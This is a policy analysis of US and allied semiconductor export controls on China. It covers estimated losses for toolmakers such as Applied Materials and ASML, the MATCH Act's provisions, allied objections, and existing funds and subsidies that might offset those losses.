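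Over the three years after a listing, suppliers' revenue was 8.6 percent lower than that of comparable firms, and they employed 6.6 percent fewer people. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. They also stopped selling to many unlisted Chinese customers, probably because they feared these customers would pass goods on to listed ones. Suppliers do not appear to have replaced the lost customers with new ones at home or in allied countries.

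The revenue effect is surprisingly large. Only 9.4 percent of the average affected supplier's customers were Chinese, so the typical firm lost almost as much revenue as if it had given up China altogether. Its Chinese customers may have been bigger than average, and the choice of cases may also have raised the estimate. In their main estimates of the effect on accounts, the researchers excluded 17 of the 156 cases because the first listing had not caused the supplier's worst share-price reaction. They report similar but less precise results with those cases included.

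These results may not fully apply to toolmakers. The sample covers all industries, and the company accounts end in 2022 and the customer data in 2023, before much of the AI boom. The number of new customers is also a poor measure of whether toolmakers have replaced lost sales, because a few large chipmakers buy most of the equipment. If TSMC doubled its order with Applied Materials, Applied would gain revenue but no new customer. The 8.6 percent figure avoids this problem because it would include the larger order.

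*Decoupling Risks* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours minimal controls, gives much bigger numbers, but they are hypothetical losses and cover chips, not the machines that make them. American chip firms earned $76.7 billion in China in 2024, and the paper considers what would happen if they lost all of that revenue, half ($38.4 billion), a quarter ($19.2 billion) or a tenth ($7.7 billion).

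ITIF chooses the barred share in the formula above, sets replacement at zero and leaves out the margin. Its largest figure is simply the industry's exposure. Its smallest scenario, a ban on sales to listed companies, is closest to the present controls. With the replacement rate and margin from the worked example, the lost profit in that scenario would be $1.4 billion. An older estimate from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has the same weakness. It puts the loss at $83 billion a year if American chip sales to China fell to zero.

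ITIF also divides the lost American sales among other countries in proportion to their existing market shares. South Korea gains the most in the full-ban scenario, $20.6 billion, including $16.1 billion from memory chips. But ITIF assumes that American firms hold half of the Chinese market for every type of chip, and admits that this is untrue. Korean firms already lead in memory, so American firms probably have less memory business in China to lose than ITIF assumes.

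Groups that want tighter controls can be just as selective. China Tech Threat's *Cash Over Country* (2023) reports that the three American toolmakers' revenue from China grew 103 percent between 2018 and 2022. Nearly all of the growth came before the October 2022 rules, so the figure cannot show whether those rules did any damage.

### Dutch, Japanese and Korean losses

Dutch and Japanese toolmakers appear to have gained from American controls at first. Crosignani and colleagues found that foreign companies already supplying a Chinese firm listed under those controls earned more revenue after the listing, and that the increase was larger for companies in countries allied with the United States. Any loss the toolmakers suffered under their own governments' later rules should be set against that gain.

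The loss from the Dutch refusal to license EUV machines is the hardest to estimate. At its 2025 gross margin, ASML would have lost about $80 million in gross profit on the $150 million machine it could not ship in 2019 if no other customer wanted it, but little if another chipmaker took it. China might have bought many more machines over the following years, but there is no sales record from which to estimate how many.

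Waivers for their Chinese factories have so far spared Samsung and SK Hynix their largest possible loss. The two firms also sell less high-bandwidth memory to China than they might without export restrictions, but this cost them little profit if they could sell the same output to AI chip designers elsewhere at a similar price. ITIF's model leaves out the two firms' losses because it counts only sales that American firms lose.

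### From the 2024 peak to the 2026 accounts

The toolmakers' reliance on China fell sharply in 2025. The table combines Rhodium's figures from before the October 2022 rules with later ones from Tom's Hardware, a technology news site.

| Firm | China revenue before the rules | China's share before the rules | Share in fiscal 2024 | Share in fiscal 2025 | China revenue in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
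| Applied Materials | $7.5bn | 33% | 37% | 30% | $8.5bn |
| Lam Research | $5.4bn | 31% | 42% | 34% | $6.2bn |
| KLA | $2.7bn | 29% | 43% | 33% | $4.0bn |

Even after the fall, the three firms together earned 20 percent more in China than before the rules. Their shares had returned to roughly the earlier level, as one would expect if Chinese buyers were using up their stockpiles. Tighter controls would also have reduced the shares, and the accounts do not separate the two causes.

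Applied Materials has given a rough figure for the effect of the American controls alone. Its finance chief, Brice Hill, told analysts that they had closed off about 10 percent of the Chinese market in fiscal 2024 and more than twice that in fiscal 2025. If the barred part was 20 percent in 2025, and Applied would have won the same share of it as of the rest, its Chinese revenue would have been about $2.1 billion higher than the actual $8.5 billion, and its gross profit about $1 billion higher. If it replaced 60 percent of those sales elsewhere, as in the worked example, it lost about $0.4 billion in gross profit. That is far less than its Chinese revenue, but still substantial for one company in one year.

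In November 2025 Applied expected Chinese spending on equipment to fall further in 2026 and AI demand for memory to offset part of the decline, according to TrendForce (2025). AI demand turned out much stronger than Applied expected. Kwon (2026) reports in *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑* that the company's revenue for the year to October 2026 rose 21 percent to a record $34.45 billion. In the last quarter alone, sales of chipmaking systems grew 64 percent to nearly $8 billion, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). The increase in sales that ASML forecast in October for 2026 is larger than its total 2025 sales in China.

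Both companies can clearly prosper under the present controls, but it is less certain how much of their loss the boom offset. That depends on whether they could have built enough machines to supply China as well.

### Losses firm enough to reimburse

A government could most reliably reimburse losses on goods that a firm had already made or ordered when a new rule stopped their sale. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on its H20 chips has a clear date and cause, and auditors can check the stock behind it. But Washington reversed the ban in July 2025 and began issuing licences in August, after Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*. If the government had paid Nvidia in May, it would have needed a way to recover money for any chips the company later sold.

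Lost servicing income is also fairly easy to measure. Toolmakers know which machines they had installed in the affected fabs and what each customer paid for servicing, and there are no replacement orders to deduct. The claim should shrink over time as machines wear out and Chinese engineers learn to maintain them.

Lost sales of new machines are harder to measure, and a government could cover them only if it agreed in advance on how to estimate them. Stockpiling inflates sales just before a ban, so an average over several years would be a better baseline, with a deduction for replacement orders. Company forecasts are no substitute. Applied's estimate of $600 million in lost sales for fiscal 2026 was out of date within weeks, when Washington suspended the wider Entity List restrictions behind it. A better basis for a claim is the $110 million of shipments that those restrictions actually blocked,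 minus whatever Applied delivered after the suspension.

The customers that firms have lost to Chinese toolmakers, and the research they might otherwise have funded, are too speculative to reimburse because no one can separate the effect of the controls from the effect of China's own policies. Falls in share prices are also unsuitable, because they already reflect the profits that investors expect a company to lose in later years. A government that paid for both the fall and the yearly losses would pay twice.

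## Why do American toolmakers and allied governments both call the rules unfair?

American toolmakers complain that they must turn away Chinese orders that foreign rivals may still fill. Allied governments complain that Washington wants to decide what their companies sell, at a greater cost to their economies than to America's. The MATCH Act, which was close to a vote in Congress in December 2026, would largely satisfy the American firms by imposing the rules the allies object to.

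### The toolmakers' case

Suppose SMIC wants an ordinary etching machine for a plant that makes 14-nanometre chips. Lam Research will almost certainly not get an American licence to supply it. Tokyo Electron needs no Japanese licence, and it can send Japanese engineers to install and maintain the machine. Washington could try to restrict the Japanese sale under the foreign direct product rule, but it has exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

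The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of American chip companies, told the Commerce Department in January 2024 that competitors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Israel and the Netherlands could still supply and support plants that American firms could not. It asked for controls agreed with those governments.

The MATCH Act's sponsors made the same complaint. Senate Democrats announced the bill in April 2026 as a way to level the global playing field for American technology. Their release also included a security argument from Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at CSET, that looser rules for foreign suppliers undermine the purpose of the American rules. He favoured approaching allies first and extending American rules abroad only afterwards.

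The Trump administration had already invoked fair competition against allied companies. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs export controls, warned Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC that he wanted to end the waivers that let them take American tools into their Chinese plants, The Wall Street Journal reported. When the Commerce Department withdrew the Korean firms' waivers that August, Kessler said it was closing loopholes that put American companies at a disadvantage. American toolmakers had little to gain from this, since the Korean firms are their customers, and Micron, the American company that competes with those firms in memory chips, was more likely to benefit.

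### How much business did rivals take?

There is good evidence that foreign firms gained from American controls, but much less that they gained at the expense of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA. The surge in China's equipment imports in mid-2023 came mostly from the Netherlands and Japan. That looks like foreign firms filling orders that American firms no longer could, but Dutch exports are largely lithography machines, which no American company makes. When ASML sells an immersion DUV machine to a Chinese fab, American toolmakers don't lose that order, and they may even gain others because the fab will also need etching and deposition tools.

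American firms compete directly with Tokyo Electron in etching and deposition, with ASM International in deposition, and with several Dutch and Japanese firms in measurement. The best evidence of backfilling is Crosignani and colleagues' finding that allied suppliers of listed Chinese firms made gains, but it doesn't show how many etching machines Tokyo Electron sold in Lam's place.

Applied Materials' estimate of the closed part of the Chinese market implies that the American rules were costing it roughly $2 billion a year in sales by fiscal 2025. Japanese firms probably took some of those orders and Chinese toolmakers took others. Some of the machines may never have been bought. Only the orders that went to allied firms support the complaint about unequal rules, and nobody has published a count of them.

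Allied governments can also point out that the three big American toolmakers earned more in China in fiscal 2025 than they did before the October 2022 rules. This makes it harder to argue that the firms' position is so bad that the Netherlands and Japan must act within months, though it doesn't refute the firms' complaint.

Washington could make the rules equal in two ways. It could relax its own to match its allies' rules, which would let American firms compete for the Chinese orders they have lost. Or it could make its allies adopt rules as strict as its own, which would not bring those orders back to American firms but would stop foreign rivals from using them to grow. Congress has chosen the stricter course. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States used to tighten its rules and give the Netherlands and Japan time to follow, but Congress now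 thinks that grace period is over.

### How the MATCH Act would work

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties, and senators introduced a companion bill. The timetable in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) starts on the day it becomes law:

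1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the chipmaking tools that China cannot make in high volume and at comparable quality. They also list the Chinese plants to cut off.
2. American diplomats immediately start asking allied governments to adopt matching controls, and the departments brief Congress on progress within 90 days.
3. By day 150, the departments either certify that every allied supplier country has adopted the controls or name the countries that have not.
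4. For each country named, the United States extends its own controls to tools and parts exported from there.
5. If the country later adopts the controls, Washington may lift its own. It must restore them within 60 days of finding that the country has materially weakened its rules.

The departments may extend the 150 days once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply. The law would expire after five years.

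Suppliers may not send a listed tool to any Chinese-owned plant, whatever chips it makes, or send any tool, however ordinary, to a listed plant. The April bill puts every immersion DUV machine on the tool list, along with tools for depositing cobalt, for making the vertical connections through stacked chips, and for cryogenic etching, which cuts deep holes at very low temperatures. Its list of plants covers those of SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, and the chipmaker Hua Hong, as well as every Chinese toolmaker.

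ASML's position under the April bill would depend on the machine and the buyer:

- It could not sell an immersion DUV machine to any Chinese-owned fab, even one making old types of chip.
- It could not sell SMIC even an older DUV machine.
- It could probably still sell that older machine to a small Chinese chipmaker with no ties to the named firms, if officials did not add the machine to the list.
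- It could sell an immersion machine to Samsung's plant in Xi'an, because the bill exempts fabs that already exist and belong to companies from outside China.

The definition of servicing includes repairs, spare-part work, remote software updates, training, troubleshooting and sharing good maintenance practice. The April bill requires a policy of denial for all of these at listed plants, so ASML could not even advise SMIC by telephone on a machine it sold years ago.

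The bill would reach foreign machines by nearly abolishing the 25 percent threshold for American components that kept ASML's EUV sale outside American control. Any controlled American content, or even a single chip made with American technology, would subject a machine to the rule. Washington could also forbid American suppliers to provide parts for machines going to China. ASML depends on American light sources, so this threat would work even if Dutch courts refused to recognise American authority over the finished machine. According to ChinaTalk, a company that defied the rule could face fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology.

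### What changed between April and December

Baumgartner softened the bill within weeks. Most of the changes first appeared in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which he offered later in April. In June he proposed adding a similar text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the annual defence bill.

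| | April bill | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Controls allies must adopt on tools | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Policy of denial | Licence required |
| Tools listed from the start | All immersion DUV, cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition and others | Tools in the two main entries of the American control list, and more lithography machines |
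| Chinese chip firms named | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, and their affiliates and partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, where American rules already restrict them |
| Existing foreign-owned fabs | Largely exempt | Largely exempt |
| Duration | Five years | Five years |

The June text would give an ally at most 300 days, up from 240. It also requires officials to consult allies when drawing up the lists.

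Some of the softening makes little difference. After the industry objected, the changes removed a nationwide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam and Tokyo Electron make. But existing controls already kept Chinese chipmakers from buying those tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers*. The June text still covers immersion machines, by citing a lithography entry in the American control list and disregarding one of its technical limits. If an ally refuses to act, the resulting American rule would still prohibit sales of any tool to the listed plants.

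The change on servicing could matter more to ASML. A licence requirement lets officials approve some work, such as safety repairs, that a policy of denial would block. But the June text does not clearly state how strict officials must be. They must certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial that applies to tools, or only that the United States and its allies must treat applications alike.

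Two clauses in the June text also protect American toolmakers directly and address the complaint about unilateral rules. One bars officials from extending the deadline in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied ones. The other states that nothing in the measure directs officials to impose controls on American firms alone, without allied controls of the same practical effect.

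Allied losses get much less attention. The April bill requires officials to brief Congress on "incentives" that might persuade allies to adopt the controls, and the June text requires a report on any additional incentives needed. Neither text provides money for incentives or delays the American rules until an ally has received any.

### Whether it has passed

By 8 December 2026 Congress had not passed the bill, though its chances had improved. In July lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so measures attached to it often become law when they would stall alone. This year's defence bill was unusually contentious. The House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212, a week after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version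 over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

In early December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said the MATCH Act was too broad and might be dropped from the defence bill and wait until 2027. But later that day, a senior House Republican released the final text of the defence bill, which included a version of the act. The House could vote on the bill that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's Reuters report, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026).

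Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that this version was softer than the original. It would still require a ban on using American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China is now allowed to buy. The measure is in the text, which Gallego had doubted, but Congress could still amend it or run out of time. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

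### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government objects first to losing control over its own export policy. "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said before flying to Washington in December to lobby against the bill, adding that the country could not accept the law taking effect (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). The Netherlands has restricted ASML's exports several times, so it accepts some limits on sales to China, but it wants Dutch ministers to be the ones who set and change them.

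Sjoerdsma had already raised the matter in June with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and with members of Congress. It was the second visit by Dutch ministers in a short time, and he seemed mainly irritated afterwards (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*). That month the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI, hoping to persuade Congress that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary. By November the government was calling the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

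The economic objection is easier to measure. In early December, JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because it expected the bill to end much of the company's Chinese business. The cut reduces ASML's expected growth but doesn't imply that the company will shrink. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf would share the loss because they supply optics and lasers for ASML's machines. According to Xinhua, Zeiss has warned that the bill would burden European firms disproportionately.

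Zeiss has a point because, although the bill treats every country's immersion machines alike, ASML makes about nine in ten of them and no American company makes any. American toolmakers already can't sell any tools to advanced Chinese fabs, so extending that rule to allies would cost the American companies little. Most of the bill's new cost would therefore fall on ASML.

### What Europe could do in return

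Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

The EU has two laws it could use if Washington goes ahead. The first, its 1996 blocking statute, can forbid European companies to comply with a foreign law that the EU has listed, and lets them sue for damages caused by that law. It would protect ASML poorly, because the company would have to choose between breaking European law and losing American parts.

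The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, fits the case better. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change its policy, which is close to what the MATCH Act does. The EU can respond with tariffs, limits on access to public contracts, or restrictions on services and intellectual property. These measures would pressure the United States without requiring ASML to disobey any government.

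But EU governments must first agree that coercion has taken place. That takes 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. The Netherlands and its five supporters have about 45 percent of the population and are nine countries short. Some of the others may not want a trade fight with Washington over one Dutch company.

### How Washington's supporters reply

The American complaint is mostly about legal sales, so Šefčovič does not answer it by arguing that European controls work and that there is no leakage. If ASML's sales of immersion machines endanger allied security, having permission for them does not justify them.

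The think tank CNAS (2026) describes the situation as a coordination problem. Restrictions work only if the supplying countries act together, and none of them wants to leave the Chinese market first. A common deadline would remove the fear of going first, because Japan and the Netherlands would each know that the other's firms could not take its orders.

Coordination prevents one country from profiting at another's expense. This is a good argument for it in etching and deposition tools, where firms from several countries compete, but a weaker one in immersion lithography. ASML's only allied rival there is Nikon, which sells few of these machines, so a Japanese promise to stop selling them to China would protect ASML from very little. The Netherlands would lose most of its Chinese sales even if every ally complied, and coordination does nothing to offset that loss.

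The strength of the American legal claim also varies, but the bill does not account for this. Washington has a reasonable case for controlling where a light source made in California goes, but a much weaker one when the only American element in a Dutch machine is a chip made in Taiwan with American equipment.

### Japan fears retaliation

Japan, like the Netherlands, has an interest in deciding its own export policy, but the risk of Chinese reprisals has weighed more heavily on Japan. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that it feared losing access to minerals it needs to make cars, so restricting a toolmaker such as Tokyo Electron could also hurt a carmaker.

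China has since restricted trade with Japan over Taiwan and other disputes. Japan may therefore have less to lose from another quarrel, or more reason to avoid giving China another pretext for restrictions. Tokyo might even prefer an American rule to a Japanese one, because it could tell Beijing that it had not chosen the restriction. This would help Japanese companies less, since China now threatens to penalize firms that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions.

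The list of plants would probably cost Japan more than the list of tools, because it would stop Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai from selling even ordinary machines to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. It would also require a bigger change in Japanese law, which in early 2025 gave Tokyo only narrow powers to block exports of unlisted machines based on who would use them. The bill would give Tokyo 150 or 240 days to adopt such a control or something with the same effect.

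American firms are already subject to this kind of rule, so it is the strongest basis for their complaint against Japan. If fairness means that direct competitors should face the same restrictions, Japan's position is harder to defend than the Netherlands'.

### Korea's changing permissions

South Korean companies complain less about the strictness of American rules than about how often they change. Samsung and SK Hynix spent many billions of dollars on their Chinese fabs before the controls existed, and they now need American permission to keep them supplied:

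- In October 2022 Washington gave both firms a one-year exemption from the new rules.
- In October 2023 it replaced this with an open-ended authorisation, known as validated end-user status, which let suppliers ship approved tools to the plants without individual licences.
- In August 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew that status with effect from 31 December. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not to expand or upgrade.
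- At the end of 2025 it approved shipments for 2026, which put the firms back on yearly permission.

The firms had moved from a temporary exemption to a permanent one and back within about three years. Yearly permission makes it hard to plan long-term investment in the plants, and the bar on upgrades will gradually make the plants less competitive. The withdrawal of the permanent exemption also hurt American toolmakers, because Applied Materials and Lam now need licences for sales to Korean customers that previously required none.

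Washington can reply that the open-ended status was a privilege it never promised to keep forever. Yearly approval also lets it stop the plants in China from adopting more advanced technology. Both points are fair, but the companies would find it easier to plan around a permanent limit on upgrades than around permission that might lapse each December.

The MATCH Act would give the Korean plants some security by exempting existing foreign-owned fabs, including all of Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China. But the exemption applies only to the bill's new controls, so the firms would still need permission under the current rules. It also wouldn't cover new fabs. And it would end if the firm sold the plant to a Chinese buyer, which would reduce the price Samsung or SK Hynix could get if it left China.

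The April bill also covered plants belonging to any company with a joint development or similar agreement with a Chinese toolmaker, and the exemption for foreign-owned fabs did not clearly apply to this provision. A Korean memory maker that helped a Chinese supplier develop a cleaning machine might have put its own fab on the list. The June text dropped the provision.

Smaller Korean toolmakers have a different grievance. Under the foreign direct product rule, Jusung Engineering may need an American licence for a sale that a Japanese competitor can make without one. Seoul could end this unequal treatment by adopting its own controls, but it would then take on the political risk of restricting China directly.

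### Selling chips while stopping tools

Washington wants its allies to stop selling chipmaking tools to China but lets American companies sell AI chips there, which is awkward for it to explain. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling H20 and MI308 chips to China. Washington later allowed sales of more powerful chips and raised its share to 25 percent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects this share as an import tariff when chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China.

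On a $1 billion order, Nvidia keeps $750 million before costs and the US Treasury gets $250 million. If the MATCH Act blocks a $1 billion order for immersion machines, ASML and the Dutch treasury get nothing. A Dutch version of the American arrangement would have let ASML keep its 2025 sales to China and brought the Dutch government about €2.4 billion.

The administration defends chip sales to China partly on commercial grounds. Its theory, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, is that America does better by selling the chips, and earning billions for its companies and Treasury, than by leaving the market to Chinese suppliers. The administration also argues that the chips are generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

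ASML could make much the same argument for selling its immersion machines, which are older technology than the EUV machines it is barred from selling to China. It could add that China will develop its own lithography machines faster if it cannot buy them. Anyone who accepts these reasons for selling a processor needs to explain why they don't also apply to ASML's machines.

A government could sensibly sell China chips to keep it dependent on foreign suppliers, and refuse it chipmaking tools to stop it from becoming independent. A processor adds a fixed amount of computing power and becomes outdated within a few years, whereas a lithography machine can print chips for decades, including replacements for the processors that Nvidia wants to sell. This would justify treating the two products differently, but it wouldn't explain why American companies and the US Treasury should receive all the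 income from chip sales while Dutch and Japanese companies bear much of the cost of restricting tools.

The policy favours chip designers over toolmakers, both American and foreign. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA face stricter rules than ASML and have no arrangement that lets them pay to sell to barred customers.

The charge of a double standard applies better to the administration than to Congress, because many of the politicians who support the MATCH Act also oppose the chip sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips much as it can block arms sales. The defence bill released in December contains a measure giving Congress power over such exports. According to McGuire, it would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. If it passes, America will come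 closer to doing what it asks of others, though a ban on Blackwell would not by itself stop sales of the older chips that Washington has licensed.

### The White House's reservations

The White House has its own reasons to be wary of the MATCH Act. President Trump has bargained with China over restrictions that the Commerce Department can now choose whether to impose. In November 2025, after he met Xi Jinping, his administration suspended its wider Entity List restrictions. The bill would turn such choices into legal duties with deadlines, and a 240-day deadline set by law would be harder to concede in negotiations.

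His officials have also resisted similar legislation. In November 2025 they pressed Congress to keep limits on AI chip exports out of that year's defence bill, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had led the effort. That fight was over Nvidia's sales, not ASML's, so it shows that they dislike Congress setting export policy more than it shows what they think of the MATCH Act. The controls were still in dispute when Trump met Xi again in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump on his dealings with Xi.

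The bill would let a reluctant administration accept allied rules that differ from the American ones, since officials can certify "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". Under the June text, they could also submit that certification to Congress in confidence. For example, the Netherlands might agree to stop sales of immersion machines to the most advanced Chinese fabs, keep some servicing under Dutch licences, and have Washington certify the package as equivalent. That would give Sjoerdsma much of what he wants, but American toolmakers could not easily check whether their rivals faced the same rules.

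## What has been proposed to offset chip suppliers' losses?

No one appears to have published a detailed plan for reimbursing allied toolmakers for the sales they lose in China. Governments and analysts have suggested other ways to soften the loss, some of which already exist. Most of the money goes to new factories, minerals or research, and firms can receive it even if they haven't lost any Chinese orders.

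| Measure | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Semiconductors Security Fund (US law, 2021) | The United States and partner governments | Projects for secure chips and supply chains | A funding agreement with partners whose controls match America's |
| International Technology Security and Innovation Fund (US law, 2022) | The United States | Chip and telecoms projects, mostly abroad | The State Department's choice of project |
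| National chip subsidies | Each country's own taxpayers | Firms that build or do research there | An approved investment |
| Trade agreements | The importing country, in lost tariffs | The partner's exporters in general | The partner's promise to adopt controls |
| Pax Silica Fund (2026) | The United States | Minerals, infrastructure and manufacturing projects | An approved project |
| Joint purchasing | Allied governments or chip buyers | Toolmakers, directly or through their customers | A commitment to buy |
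| Mutual aid | Allies | Countries and firms that China punishes | Chinese retaliation |
| Direct reimbursement | Undecided | Firms that lost sales | A barred sale |

### The fund Congress authorised in 2021

The nearest thing in law is the Multilateral Semiconductors Security Fund. Congress authorised it in a defence act that became law on 1 January 2021, almost two years before the first large chip controls. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the money would move in three steps:

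1. The Treasury sets up a trust fund and Congress votes money into it. The Treasury invests whatever the fund doesn't immediately need in American government debt, and the interest stays in the fund.
2. The State Department agrees with partner governments on a "common funding mechanism", a shared pool to which the partners are meant to contribute as well.
3. The State Department spends the American money through that pool on developing and adopting "measurably secure" chips and supply chains, including joint research.

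Before signing an agreement, the Secretary of State must ensure that each partner's licensing policy on chip technology for China is "substantively equivalent" to America's. The section doesn't define the phrase, and a strict reading would have left the fund with hardly any partners. At the start of 2025, no ally had publicly blacklisted Chinese chip and AI firms as the United States had, according to CSIS's survey of allied export law. Japan reportedly did not apply a presumption of denial under its 2023 controls. If equivalence means a similar practical effect, the Netherlands and Japan would be more likely to qualify, at least for lithography.

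The fund makes export controls a condition of funding, but it has no way to measure lost sales or compensate for them. If the Netherlands adopted every American rule and ASML lost €5 billion of orders as a result, ASML could not claim that money from the fund. It might win part of a joint research project on secure chips, but so might a Dutch company that has never sold anything to China.

The State Department is also supposed to press partners to disclose their chip subsidies, including tax breaks, and to coordinate their screening of foreign investment. It must notify Congress 15 days before committing more than $1 million, and name the recipient. Members of Congress who oppose a large payment to a profitable foreign toolmaker would therefore learn of it before the money was committed.

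It is unclear whether the Treasury ever set up the trust fund. If it hasn't, the law requires it to explain why to Congress every year. In December 2023 Congress repealed a separate requirement for the State Department to report annually on how it was carrying out the section. By then Congress had put some money for the same purposes in another fund.

### The $500 million that went to the State Department

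U.S. Congress' *CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022), America's main chip subsidy law, provided the money. It created the International Technology Security and Innovation (ITSI) Fund, with $100 million a year for fiscal years 2023 to 2027. One of the fund's purposes is to carry out the 2021 section, so the State Department could use it for a common pool with allies. But the fund must also pay for secure telecoms networks and other emerging technologies.

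The State Department's plans for its CHIPS Act fund had little to do with lost sales. *State Department Rolls Out Plans for CHIPS Act Fund* (Thomas 2023) lists more varied sources of minerals, new capacity for assembling and testing chips in the Indo-Pacific and the Americas, and cooperation on export controls. Nearly 60 percent of the first year's budget, or less than $60 million, was for semiconductors, according to CSIS's *Protect, Promote, Secure*. The part for export controls pays for developing joint policies and good licensing practice, which helps the officials who run the controls but not the firms that lose sales.

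Experts at three CSIS roundtables worried that the State Department would spread the fund across too many countries and projects, and many wanted a few pilot projects instead. Even if well targeted, the fund could do little for a large toolmaker. ASML's Chinese business made roughly €5 billion in gross profit in 2025, and the fund's entire five-year budget equals about one month of that profit. Some of the money was still available in December 2025, when the White House budget office listed $5.8 million of CHIPS Act funds in the State Department's account for diplomatic programmes (OMB, 2025).

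### National subsidies as a cushion

National subsidies are far larger. The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion for plants in the United States and $11 billion for research. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a congressional audit, counts 49 projects at 24 companies, with about $31.7 billion in grants and similar awards. The Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion by April 2026. Foreign companies can apply, but they must spend the money on American sites.

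CHIPS Act subsidies can help a company whose Chinese business is at risk. Samsung, which owns a fab in Xi'an, China, won about $4.7 billion towards a $37 billion investment in Texas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). But the award was for building in Texas, and Samsung would have qualified for it without owning a fab in China.

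Toolmakers have had less success. Applied Materials spent more than a year promoting a $4 billion research centre in Silicon Valley, for which it hoped to get a federal grant. The Commerce Department turned it down in July 2024 because the project didn't qualify under a programme meant for large chip factories, as Bloomberg's *Applied Materials Is Denied US Chips Grant for $4 Billion Silicon Valley* (2024) reports. In October 2025 the department opened another part of the programme to equipment projects of any size, but the first seven projects it funded under that part were for materials, according to GAO. The department has also cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion of the original $11 billion, and some of those awards might have paid for work that toolmakers could use.

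A tax credit is more useful to toolmakers, because it covers factories that make chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Congress raised it from 25 to 35 percent of capital costs in 2025, so a toolmaker that spends $1 billion on an eligible American factory can get $350 million back. The amount doesn't depend on lost Chinese sales. A rival with no Chinese customers gets the same credit, and a toolmaker that loses $1 billion of sales in China but builds nothing gets nothing. The credit also doesn't cover factories in Singapore or Malaysia, where American toolmakers have been expanding. Unless Congress extends it, only projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026 will qualify.

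Subsidies can also help toolmakers indirectly, since chipmakers have to buy machines for new fabs. Samsung, for example, may buy from Applied Materials, ASML and Tokyo Electron for its Texas plants. The grant to Samsung offsets the toolmakers' lost sales to China only to the extent that it adds capacity no one would otherwise have built. If Samsung would have built the same capacity in South Korea without the grant, the toolmakers would have sold the machines anyway. CEPA, a Washington think tank, expects Japanese and Korean companies to reduce new technology investment in China and suggests that some could build in the United States to get the subsidies.

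American support also comes with conditions that make it poor compensation. The CHIPS Act forbids recipients to spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, so it cannot simply replace profit that shareholders would have received. The Trump administration now asks some recipients for shares as well. Intel gave the government a 9.9 percent stake in return for $8.9 billion, and USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave up shares worth $277 million for a grant of the same amount. A firm that pays full value for its subsidy in shares has raised useful capital but has not been compensated for its loss.

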